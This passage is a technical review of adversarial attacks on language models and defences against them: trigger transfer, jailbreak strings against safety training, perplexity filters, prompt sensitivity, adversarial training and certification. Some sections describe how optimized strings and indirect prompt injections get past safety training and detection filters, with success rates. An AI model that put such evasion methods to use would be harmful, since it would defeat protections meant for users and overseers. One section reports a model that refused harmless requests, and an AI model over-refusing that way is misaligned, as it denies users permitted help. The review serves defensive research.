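Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, found that triggers transferred best between classifiers built on the same pre-trained embeddings. They divided a trigger's success rate on a new classifier by the rate for triggers optimized on that classifier. For film reviews, triggers from a classifier with BERT embeddings had ratios of 1.16 and 1.56 on two other BERT-based classifiers, so they worked better than those optimized on the new classifiers. On classifiers with other embeddings, the ratio was at most 0.10. Shared embeddings give classifiers a partly shared arrangement of features, and Stevinson and colleagues also found that sharing such an arrangement favors transfer.

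*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) reports the main negative result. The researchers tested strings aimed at safety training on 13 open models. The strings transferred inconsistently, and especially poorly to models trained for safety on people's preferences between answers. They did not transfer reliably even between two sizes of Llama 2. Meade and colleagues could reproduce some of the earlier successes that gave such strings a reputation for working everywhere, and they do not claim that transferable strings can't exist.

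These results are compatible with the success of the evil twins. A twin prompts the models for something any of them would readily do, such as explaining how stars form, so it only has to convey the subject. The strings in the negative study had to overcome training against the behavior they were meant to produce. Some barely worked even on the model they were optimized for, so there was little effect to transfer. Meade and colleagues also subtracted the success rate without the string, while the twins' ratings had no such baseline.

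The effect of model size on transfer is unclear. Among the Pythia models, Melamed and colleagues found that twins transferred well from large models to small ones but less well from small to large. In the fact-retrieval study, Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues found that prompts from larger models tended to lose more accuracy when used on other models (correlation 0.6), but they have no clear explanation for this.

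### Detection by perplexity

Garbled strings are easy to recognize because almost every token in them is unexpected. In *Talking Nonsense*, their average loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 124,000, compared with about 60 for natural prompts. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) reports perplexities between about 6 and 320 for readable test prompts and above 6,000 for most garbled strings. A filter that rejected everything above 1,000 would separate these two groups almost perfectly.

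Real users write less predictably than people who write test prompts. Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of readable prompts. The filter caught practically every garbled string, but it also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions, averaged over five models. A stricter version checked every stretch of ten tokens separately, because a short garbled passage hardly changes the average perplexity of a long prompt. It flagged 9% of ordinary instructions.

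If one prompt in 10,000 contained a garbled string, a million prompts would contain 100. The stricter filter would flag them along with about 90,000 harmless prompts, or 900 false alarms for each real case. Jain and colleagues consider rejecting that many harmless requests unacceptable, and suggest passing flagged prompts to other checks instead.

Perplexity measures how unusual a text is, not its effect on a model, so the filter is unlikely to flag adversarial text that reads normally. In the 2025 comparison, optimized strings that looked like ordinary language had perplexities of 12 to 270, within the range of the readable prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google's tests of a perplexity filter on Gemini 2.0. Three kinds of automatically generated attack still succeeded 65% to 99.8% of the time, and the printed examples are mostly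 instructions in plain English.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured how well perplexity separates fluent adversarial documents from the genuine texts that a model consults before answering. AUC is the chance that a random adversarial document has a higher perplexity than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. It was 0.548 for one set of general questions and 0.760 for another. For financial questions it was 0.197, because the adversarial documents were easier to predict than the genuine ones, with an average perplexity of 11.4 compared with 20.1. A filter for high perplexity missed all of the adversarial documents in the financial set, and a filter for low perplexity would have penalized the most reliable genuine passages.

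## How much ordinary changes of wording alter predictions

Optimized strings show how badly a model can respond to text chosen to mislead it, but they are poor evidence of how it responds when a user makes a typing error or rephrases a question. Researchers call the effect of such changes prompt sensitivity, provided the meaning stays the same.

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a HotFlip-style search to replace tokens in encyclopedia passages, then compared the results with random replacements at the same positions. The searched tokens disrupted the output more in all six models, four versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. Ordinary changes of wording had less effect than random ones. Replacing 30% of the tokens at random raised the smallest GPT-2's average loss from 3.9 to 8.6, while replacing words with dictionary synonyms at the same rate raised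 it to 5.4. Part of this difference probably arises because the loss includes the replaced tokens themselves, and a synonym is easier to predict than a random token.

Testing ordinary changes of wording differs from adversarial search in degree, since a researcher who tries many wordings and reports the gap between the best and the worst is also running a small search. Suppose a model's accuracy across wordings is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected gap is then about 6.5 points with 12 wordings and 10 points with 100, although the model is equally sensitive in both cases.

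### Early measurements

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews three 2024 studies that made prompt sensitivity widely known, all of which reported large performance gaps between equivalent prompts. Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found accuracy differences of up to 76 points. Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased instructions and evaluated more than 6.5 million instances across 20 models and 39 tasks. The paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompts and 45.48 points higher, or about 55%, with its best.

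Cao and colleagues also found that larger models were no less sensitive to wording. Average performance was higher for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model than for the 7-billion one, but the standard deviation across prompts was also slightly higher, at 0.156 compared with 0.133. These results are now mainly of historical interest, and the figures of 76 and 45 points are extremes, so they don't estimate the effect of a typical rewording.

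### Results for newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models on six sets of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. Newer models have since overtaken Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over the six sets. Each figure is for the most harmful change in its group, so these are also worst cases, but only within those groups.

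| Model | Typos, spacing and other changes to words | Quotation marks, spaces or new lines around the prompt | Added persona, emotional phrase or explanation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
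| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

The strongest models are much less sensitive than the weakest to the characters around a prompt, but at most slightly less sensitive to damaged words. GPT-5 lost as much from changes to words as a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, however, so its figures probably understate what it can do. Paraphrasing did little harm to any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases may have been easier to read than the original questions because GPT-4o wrote them.

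Changes do more harm when combined. When Romanou and colleagues applied two changes in a row to the MMLU questions, Qwen3 8B lost up to about 45 points. A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, though that figure may overstate the problem because it includes swaps between nearly tied models.

Some of the changes might have made the questions harder for people too. Romanou and colleagues checked samples and found that 99.8% kept all the information needed for the answer. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) applied a stricter test to a similar catalog of changes, using Llama 3.3 70B to check whether the changed text still meant the same. Every formatting change passed, but only 74% of changes to words did. A question with missing words can thus remain answerable without meaning exactly the same as the original.

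Average accuracy can stay almost the same even when many individual answers change. Tran reports that swapping easily confused words in school science questions changed around fifty answers per model but left each model's accuracy almost unchanged, because about as many answers became right as became wrong.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, counted such cases in larger models. They took MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly and gave it six published rewrites of each. Qwen3-32B answered 8.06% of 2,394 rewrites incorrectly, and Gemma 4 31B answered 7.20% of 2,568 incorrectly. An AI-assisted check found that many of the rewrites might have changed the task, but Qwen's failure rate was no lower among those that passed (8.60%) than among those that didn't (7.42%). On ReClor, which tests logical reading, the researchers used only rewrites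 that an AI reviewer had approved, and the failure rates were 2.48% for Qwen and 2.06% for Gemma.

The failures were concentrated in certain questions. At least one of the six rewrites made Qwen fail on 93 of 399 MMLU questions, or 23%. With an independent 8.06% chance of failure for each rewrite, about 40% of questions would have been affected. But even a fragile question rarely has a wording that always fails. In a later ReClor test with four orders of the answer options, 28 of the 32 rewrites that caused an error did so in only one order, and none did so in all four. Sadrieh found a similar pattern in four other models, where the specific combination of wording and example accounted for 54% of the variability per example. Searching for one wording that suits every question is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

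### Separating wording from chance

A model that samples its answers can respond differently to the same prompt, so rewording a prompt may not be what changed the answer. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time whatever the wording, one of two runs will be right and the other wrong 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A study that runs each wording once would count all these differences as prompt sensitivity.

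Running each wording several times solves this. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of a correct answer under two wordings. Two runs with different wordings disagree with probability

q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁),

while two runs with the same wording disagree, averaged over the two wordings, with probability

q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂).

The difference between the two rates is exactly (q₁ − q₂)². With q₁ = 0.9 and q₂ = 0.7, the rates are 34% and 30%, so the wording accounts for only 4 percentage points of disagreement.

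Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, and they acknowledge that their measure of prompt sensitivity is therefore an upper limit. Their measure starts from pᵢ, the share of wordings under which a model answers question i correctly. The variance of correctness over all questions and wordings is

variance of pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The first term is large when some questions are consistently harder than others, and the second is large when answers to the same question are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The "brittleness score" is the second term's share of the total. It was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

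These shares are easy to misread because they can rise without a model becoming more sensitive to wording. If a model always gets 80 of 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong and gets 10 right under half of the wordings, the second term is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 and the total is 0.1275, so the share is 20%. If the model then learns to answer the 10 questions it always got wrong, the second term stays at 0.025 but the total falls to 0.0475. The share rises to 53%, although the same 10 questions are unstable in both cases. Romanou and colleagues similarly explain the high shares for MMLU and GPQA, where they think many models have reached similar levels. The drop in accuracy and the number of changed answers are better measures for comparing models.

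Hu and colleagues took whichever of the letters A to D the model gave the highest score, instead of sampling an answer, so their failure rates do not come from randomness in choosing tokens.

### Does rigid scoring exaggerate the effect?

Taking the letter with the highest score as the model's answer can also mislead, since the model may write a different answer. A program that looks for a fixed answer format can mark a correct answer wrong, for example when the model writes out the option instead of naming its letter. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from scoring methods like these.

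In one study, researchers gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates for each. A template is the fixed text around a question, such as the instruction and the option labels. The researchers scored the answers with the usual methods and then with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the correct answer and judged whether the model's response matched it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With Gemini as the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

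Hua and colleagues also state that accuracy under the judge varied by 0.17, or 17 points. That cannot be right, because 12 values with a range of 17 points must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. A range of 0.017 would fit, so the figure is probably a misprint.

The usual scoring also made the ranking of models look unstable. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between rankings under different templates was 0.30 with the usual scoring and 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA, the correlation rose less, from 0.15 to 0.50. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.90 for GPQA, but that figure includes three commercial models, whose higher accuracy probably makes the order easier to preserve. On a set of mathematics problems, a program that recognizes equivalent expressions gave almost the same result as the judge (0.96 in both cases), so careful rules can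 work as well as an AI judge.

The same paper provides the strongest evidence that some sensitivity is real. Human annotators graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was correct under some templates and wrong under others. The figure was 12% for short factual questions and 48% for GPQA. Sampling doesn't explain these changes, because the models always picked their most probable token. Hua and colleagues present the other 73% of questions as evidence of stability.

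Annotators judged that 14% of Gemma 2's answers on ARC-Challenge changed in correctness, though its average accuracy hardly moved. If the scoring is good, the template therefore matters little when comparing models by their averages, but it still matters to someone who relies on the answer to a single difficult question.

Later studies have answered the objection only in part. Hu and colleagues measured failures by the scores for letters, a method Hua and colleagues consider unreliable. Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.61 points when extra characters were added around its prompts, but some of that loss might also come from correct answers in an unexpected form. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.49 points from changes to words but only 1.87 from extra characters. This result is harder to attribute to scoring because all of its prompts asked for an answer in the same form.

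### Liu and Chu's explanation

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) try to explain the effect with the first-order estimate. They tested eleven models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 series. The prompts combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets, and they also tested 500 open-ended instructions. They read the log-probability of the correct next token directly, so there was no sampling noise.

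Let h be the hidden state, the vector that a layer passes on to the next one, and let Δh be the difference between the hidden states for two wordings. If g is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to h, the first-order estimate is Δ log p ≈ g·Δh. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

|Δ log p| ≤ |g| |Δh|.

This limits the estimate, not the true change, because it leaves out curvature.

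In Llama 3.2 3B, |Δh| grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient became shorter, but the product still rose. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, in which pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the network. They conclude that language models spread equivalent prompts apart instead of grouping them, and that this allows their outputs to differ.

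Liu and Chu then compared three kinds of edit, changing one, two or three places in a prompt. Typing errors usually produced the largest |Δh|, followed by formatting errors such as extra spaces and misplaced capitals, and then paraphrases in which GPT-5.4 replaced single words. They attribute this order to tokenization, which typos disrupt the most. Claude Opus 4.5 likewise lost much more accuracy from damaged words than from paraphrases. Liu and Chu also compared synonyms with rearranged tokens, but their main text and appendix give opposite results.

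To test whether Δh causes the change in output, they ran the model on one wording and, at a chosen layer, replaced its hidden state with the one from the other wording. In Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the average |Δ log p| without the replacement was 2.49, so the probability of the correct answer differed by a factor of about 12. The average fell to 1.66 when they replaced the hidden state a quarter of the way through the network, to 1.06 at the halfway point, and to 0.73, a factor of about 2, at three quarters. All eleven models showed the same pattern.

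The change reaches the bound only if Δh points along the gradient. A random Δh of the same length would have far less effect, as in the example with 15,360 coordinates. The bound doesn't determine where a rewording falls between these two cases.

The growth of |Δh| is also weak evidence that prompts spread apart, because hidden states may become longer from layer to layer. Two vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60° are 1 apart, while two vectors of length 100 at 30° are about 52 apart, even though they point in more similar directions. Liu and Chu rescaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1 before measuring distances, but their formula for language models uses the unscaled difference. The two networks may therefore differ less than they appear to.

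A bound that rises from layer to layer would not by itself mean that the output is more sensitive either. The output differs by the same amount whichever layer is used to calculate the bound, so if the bounds held exactly, the smallest one would apply. In the first layers |Δh| is close to zero, yet the outputs differ. One reason is that the calculation uses only one vector per layer, and attention in later layers can bring in differences from other positions in the prompt.

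The replacement test shows that the difference in hidden states carries the effect of the rewording. It does not show that the length of this difference matters more than its direction, because replacing the state removes both. The larger reductions in deeper layers are unsurprising, since a later replacement leaves fewer layers in which other differences can enter.

Liu and Chu also report that, within each model series, a higher average bound correlated with a higher PromptSensiScore, which is the share of template pairs that differ in correctness on the same question. If one of 12 templates gives a different result from the rest, 11 of the 66 pairs differ, so the score is 0.17. The correlation supports their account but is only suggestive, because each series has only two or three models.

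### Why equally large internal changes differ in effect

To test the role of direction, Hu and colleagues tracked the difference between the hidden states for an original question and its rewrite from one layer to a later one. The later difference is a rescaled copy of the earlier one plus a component at right angles to it. For example, if the earlier difference is (1, 0), the later one might be (1, 1) or (1, −1). Both have a length of about 1.41, but if the margin increases with the second coordinate, (1, 1) shifts the model toward the correct answer and (1, −1) shifts it away.

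For 72 rewrites that Qwen3-32B had answered incorrectly, researchers moved the model's hidden state in a late layer halfway back towards its value for the original question. This corrected 51.4% of the answers and raised the margin of the right answer by 2.15 on average. Random moves of the same length corrected 2.8% and raised the margin by 0.01, so length alone explains very little of the effect. The effective direction differed for each question, so the result doesn't reveal a general "fragile" direction that one could remove from the model.

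The model's margin on the original question predicted which rewrites would fail with an AUC of 0.869, where 0.5 is chance. A first-order estimate that combined the margin with the gradient halfway through the network reached only 0.683. Gradients at a single point are evidently a poor guide to the effect of changes as large as a rewording.

Combining the margin with the size of the internal difference and how much that difference grew between two late layers raised the AUC to 0.953. But Hu and colleagues chose those layers using the same questions. On ReClor, the combined score reached 0.926, compared with 0.956 for the margin alone. A small margin is therefore the simplest sign that rewording a question may change the answer.

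### Changes inside the model

An unchanged answer does not mean that the model has processed two prompts in the same way. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for hidden changes in 50 open models. They define the interaction of a set of words as the effect that appears only when all of them are present. For two words it is

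I = v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither),

where v is the log-odds of the correct answer when the researchers mask the remaining words. If these values are 2.0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0, the interaction is 1.5.

Qin and colleagues changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template for a question about which of four animals does not lay eggs, and the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" stayed almost the same (0.62 and 0.61), but the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Across the dataset, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign when the answer changed. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of them reversed sign or at least doubled or halved.

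Larger models were less sensitive by this measure, as were models given examples of the task in the prompt. Models that use all their weights for every token were generally less sensitive than those that use only some, and fine-tuning on instructions also reduced sensitivity. These factors mainly stabilized interactions among a few words, and interactions among many words remained the most sensitive.

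Some of this instability follows from how interactions are defined. An interaction of four words adds and subtracts 16 values of v. If each value shifted independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the interaction would shift with a standard deviation of 0.4. Interactions among many words would therefore look fragile even in a model whose outputs changed very little. The definition also guarantees that the interactions add up to the model's output, so the fact that they do is not evidence that the model reasons with them.

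Chan and colleagues compared GPT-2's hidden states for clean and altered text, layer by layer. Typos and random characters generally reduced the similarity most, while shuffling tokens within a short stretch had less effect. The comparison isn't entirely fair because they applied typos per character, and changing 5% of characters alters about 23% of five-letter words. Typos also change the number of tokens, so the researchers were partly comparing states for different places in the text. Liu and Chu's ranking is better evidence because they controlled how many places each edit changed.

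Chan and colleagues restored the clean output of one attention head at a time to see which parts of the model pass on the damage. Restoring heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to made the most difference. The correlation between this tendency and the recovery in loss was 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffled ones. Copying may spread the damage, but Chan and colleagues caution that the correlation doesn't establish it as the cause.

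### Does longer reasoning dampen a change in the input?

A model that reasons in several steps might recover from an awkward wording along the way. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, claim to prove that more steps reduce the effect of an input change but can never remove it. In their model, each step computes a new state from the previous state and the input. A difference in the previous state grows by a factor of at most γ, which they assume is below 1, and a difference δ in the input adds at most C|δ|. After K steps, the difference in the output is at most

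(Aγᴷ + C(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ)) |δ|,

where A is the largest possible ratio of the difference after the first step to |δ|.

The bound doesn't support the first claim. It falls as the number of steps K grows only if A is greater than C/(1 − γ). But both versions of the prompt start from the same state, so the first step can only add the input's contribution, and A is at most C. The bound therefore rises with K. With γ = 0.5 and A = C = 1, it is 1.5 after one step and 1.75 after two, and it approaches 2. The second claim doesn't follow either, because the effect could be zero even if its upper limit is above zero.

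Separate evidence comes from experiments in which Wang and colleagues gave four models many versions of each prompt and measured how much the final answers varied, on a scale from 0 for identical answers to 1. Variation generally fell as the number of reasoning steps rose, but it levelled off above zero when the researchers asked for up to 16 steps. On mathematics problems, it was 0.366 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.158 for a version trained to reason at length. That version also solved 64.8% of the problems, compared with 45.8% for the original, so its answers may vary less partly because more of them are correct.

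Romanou and colleagues found that typos, missing function words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 2.79 points when it answered directly and by 2.38 points when it reasoned first. Reasoning therefore removed only about 15% of the loss, although it raised the model's accuracy overall. The changes also lowered the quality of the written reasoning, as rated by GPT-5, so they can affect the steps that might have corrected for them.

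## How far training can reduce the sensitivity

Adversarial training makes the search for harmful inputs part of training. It looks for the weights θ that minimize

average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where the maximum covers every perturbation δ within the allowed radius. The inner part is an adversarial search for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer part is an ordinary training step, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed input. The two alternate because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do.

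### Training on perturbed embeddings

For the inner search, Miyato and colleagues took a single gradient step of length ε on the embeddings of a text, which requires little compute. They added the loss on the perturbed embeddings to the ordinary loss and trained a film review classifier on the sum.

A network could lower this sum without becoming less sensitive by making its embeddings so large that the perturbation is negligible in comparison. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by normalizing the embeddings. They subtracted each coordinate's average over the vocabulary and divided the result by the coordinate's standard deviation, giving frequent words more weight in both statistics. Suppose a vocabulary has two equally frequent words, and a coordinate is 3 for one and 5 for the other. The normalized values are −1 and 1, and they stay the same if the network multiplies the original values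 by 100.

A second version of the method finds the perturbation that changes the output probabilities most, and trains the network to keep those probabilities the same when the perturbation is applied. This requires no labels, so the researchers could also train on 50,000 unlabelled reviews. The error rate on ordinary reviews fell from 7.39% to 5.91%, and every adversarial version did better than every control with random noise. Adversarial training also moved "bad" out of the ten nearest neighbours of "good", while training with noise did not.

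Miyato and colleagues' method improved ordinary accuracy. They did not intend it as a defence, since the perturbed embeddings match no words and an attacker would presumably have no access to the embedding layer.

### From embeddings to real text

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether training on embeddings also protects against real edits. They trained their news classifier in four ways and then attacked each version with HotFlip, allowing only character replacements:

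| Training | Error on unaltered news | Success of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With perturbed embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With character changes found without gradients | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With character changes chosen by gradient | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on embeddings lowered the success rate by about 11 points, and training on real edits chosen by gradient lowered it by 29. Neither increased the error on unaltered news, but even the best version failed on more than two thirds of the items. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the weak search used in training. To save time, they replaced 20% of the characters at once using a single gradient, whereas the test used a beam search that recomputed the gradient after each edit. They also left insertions and deletions out of both training and testing, so the table may overstate the protection against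 other edits.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, obtained better results when they trained five language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters to resist text meant to get around their safety training. The inner search took ten gradient steps on the embeddings, within a radius of 5–10% of the average embedding length. The trained models were much more robust to attacks in real text, including strings from a coordinate gradient search, which the training had never used. Fine-tuning one model in the same way without perturbations did not improve its robustness, so the perturbations must have been responsible.

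However, the test covered only 40 requests, and one method that rewrites the whole prompt still often succeeded against two of the models. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding perturbations and its loss under coordinate gradient search. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation that strong would give with only four data points, so the result is weak evidence that one kind of robustness predicts the other.

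The different tasks probably explain part of the contrast with HotFlip. The news classifier still had to distinguish four topics, while the language models learned to give one fixed refusal to every perturbed request. A single reply is easier to make robust, but a model may start giving it too often. Xhonneux and colleagues found this problem in a model that other researchers had trained on optimized strings. It refused "Tell me a story" but complied with "Could you please tell me a story?", apparently because the requests in its training data were nearly all commands. The training had made the model more sensitive to an ordinary change of wording. Common benchmarks missed the problem because they leave out the template that normally surrounds a user's message. The models trained on embeddings refused far fewer harmless requests.

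The main advantage of working with embeddings is that it takes less computation. Finding one perturbation took 20 forward and backward passes, compared with 2,570 for one optimized string, and the whole training took 299 times less computation. A weight update took 3.2 seconds instead of 1,567.8, though on a quarter as many examples. One gradient step instead of ten gave similar robustness but had a slightly worse effect on the model's general abilities.

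### A theory of the transfer to real inputs

A radius of 5–10% of an embedding's length is usually too small to reach another token, so it is not obvious why such training should help against real text. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical explanation for a much simpler model. Its prompt consists of N solved examples of a linear regression problem, and it has to predict the answer to one more. Training perturbs the embeddings of the examples by up to ε. The test instead perturbs the raw inputs of the last M examples by up to ρ each. Fu and Wang prove that the expected error in this test is at most

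C · (1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + C′,

where C and C′ are constants. The σ's are the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches vectors in d perpendicular directions, and σ_min is the smallest.

The bound falls as ε grows. With two singular values of 1, the fraction is 2 for ε = 0, 1 for ε = 1 and 0.12 for ε = 2. The bound is also lower for embedding matrices that stretch all directions about equally. For ε = 1, singular values of 2 and 0.5 give a fraction of 15 instead of 1.

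The proof makes several strong assumptions:

- The model has a single attention layer without a softmax.
- The inputs and the regression weights follow normal distributions.
- Training starts from a special set of weights, many of them zero, and minimizes an upper bound on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself.
- The embeddings have no more dimensions than the raw inputs.

Even the "real" inputs in the theorem are continuous vectors that change by small amounts, so the proof doesn't cover token swaps. Lowering the upper bound does not guarantee a lower error, especially since C′ remains however large ε is. The bound falls as ε grows only if the singular values stay the same. If the model doubles its embeddings when ε doubles, the fraction does not change. Miyato and colleagues closed the same loophole by normalizing the embeddings.

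Fu and Wang then tested the idea on six language models. They compared ordinary training on perturbed embeddings with a version that also penalizes differences among the singular values. The table shows how often a coordinate gradient search got past the models' safety training, and how often a judge preferred their answers to ordinary instructions over those of an older model:

| Model | Search success: original | Embedding training | With penalty | Answers preferred: original | Embedding training | With penalty |
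|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.86% | 36.66% | 65.13% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 90.96% | 15.76% | 29.09% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.70% | 67.51% | 65.76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 85.99% | 45.71% | 29.74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.14% | 77.07% | 74.06% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 63.96% | 41.75% | 40.37% |

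Embedding training made every model more robust but worsened its ordinary answers, drastically in Mistral's case. Xhonneux and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied the radius and the strength of training on one model. At one extreme the model was robust but useless, and at the other it was slightly more capable than the original but less robust.

The penalty greatly improved Vicuna's answers but made Llama 3.1's worse. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the singular values, because Fu and Wang gave the adversarial part of the loss only a fifth as much weight when they used the penalty. Changing the penalty's weight made little consistent difference. The experiments confirm that embedding training works against real text, but they give little support to this explanation of why it works.

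### Certified robustness

All the results so far depend on the search used to test the model, and a stronger search might find more successful attacks. A certificate removes this dependence by proving that no perturbation within a given radius changes the output. *CluCERT* (2025) defines the certified radius of a text as a number d such that the label stays the same no matter which d tokens an attacker replaces, or how. The largest number of replacements the model can withstand on that text may be higher than d, but it is lower than the number used in any successful attack.

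*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verification method for transformers. Finding the smallest possible margin within the radius is NP-hard even for simple networks, so the method computes a lower bound on it. If the bound is positive, the answer cannot change within that radius. The simplest way to get a bound is to track the highest and lowest possible value of each unit from layer to layer, but this ignores how the units depend on one another. Suppose two units both equal x, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the separate ranges allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Shi and colleagues instead bound each unit by linear functions of earlier ones, so that shared terms can cancel. Attention is the hardest part to bound because it multiplies queries by keys, and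 the perturbation changes both.

Certified radii around embeddings are still tiny. For film reviews, Zhang and colleagues certified changes of up to 0.002 per coordinate, far too small to reach another token. They also tested GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on 50 inputs with the same radius. They certified that the most probable next token would stay ahead of the 19 runners-up for 90% of the inputs, and ahead of the whole vocabulary for 40%. In both tests, part of the error bound came from sampling, so the certificates are not complete proofs.

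The method's computing time also grows quickly. For GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, checking the attention pattern of a single layer took about 2,700 seconds per input. Zhang and colleagues could certify 41.1% of the patterns, while a search failed to change 90.9%. About half the patterns were neither certified nor changed, so their status remains unknown.

**Certificates for edits.** Tracking ranges of embeddings works poorly for real text. If any character can replace any other at any position, each range must include the whole alphabet, so the ranges together include every text of the same length. Earlier methods avoided this by allowing only replacements from short lists of synonyms. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, instead use the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of character insertions,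 deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. They calculate an upper bound, G, on how much one edit can change the margin. An item's certified radius is its margin divided by G, rounded down. With a margin of 2.4 and G = 1, no two edits can change the label.

G is a Lipschitz constant, and calculating it as the product of the layers' constants would normally make it very large. As Luo and colleagues explain, the method keeps G at 1 or less by dividing each layer's output by that layer's constant during training. The resulting news classifier was correct and certified for one edit on 38.80% of items, and for two edits on 13.93%. HotFlip needed about eight edits on average to mislead its own news classifier, so the certificates cover far fewer edits than typical attacks use. The certificates also apply only to convolutional networks, which are simpler than transformers.

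**Randomized smoothing** can certify larger models because it treats the model as a black box. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each one and takes a vote. Suppose each copy keeps each word with a probability of 10%. If someone replaces three words, all three are missing from 0.9³ = 73% of the copies, so the replacement can change at most 27% of the votes. A label with 80% of the votes would still have at least 53%. With four replaced words it might have only 46%, so the certified radius is three words. The drawback is that the model has to classify texts from about a tenth of their words.

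Smoothing certificates hold only with high probability, because they rely on a sample of the possible copies. The methods listed in *NLP Verification* (2024) used 5,000 to 30,050 copies, accepted error probabilities of 0.1% to 5%, and mostly covered word substitutions. *AdaptDel* (2025) adapts the share of deleted words to each text, which increased the average certified radius by more than 50% and the median number of covered texts by up to 30 orders of magnitude. A small increase in radius can produce an increase of that size in the number of texts. For a 200-word text and a vocabulary of 30,000, allowing five replaced words instead of none multiplies the number of possible texts by more than 10³⁰.

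### What scale changes

A larger model is not reliably more robust. Howe and colleagues found that size helped on film reviews, but on spam detection a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to mislead than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the task was to judge which of two words was longer. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three reward models, which score the quality of answers. The one with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than those with 1 billion and 8 billion.

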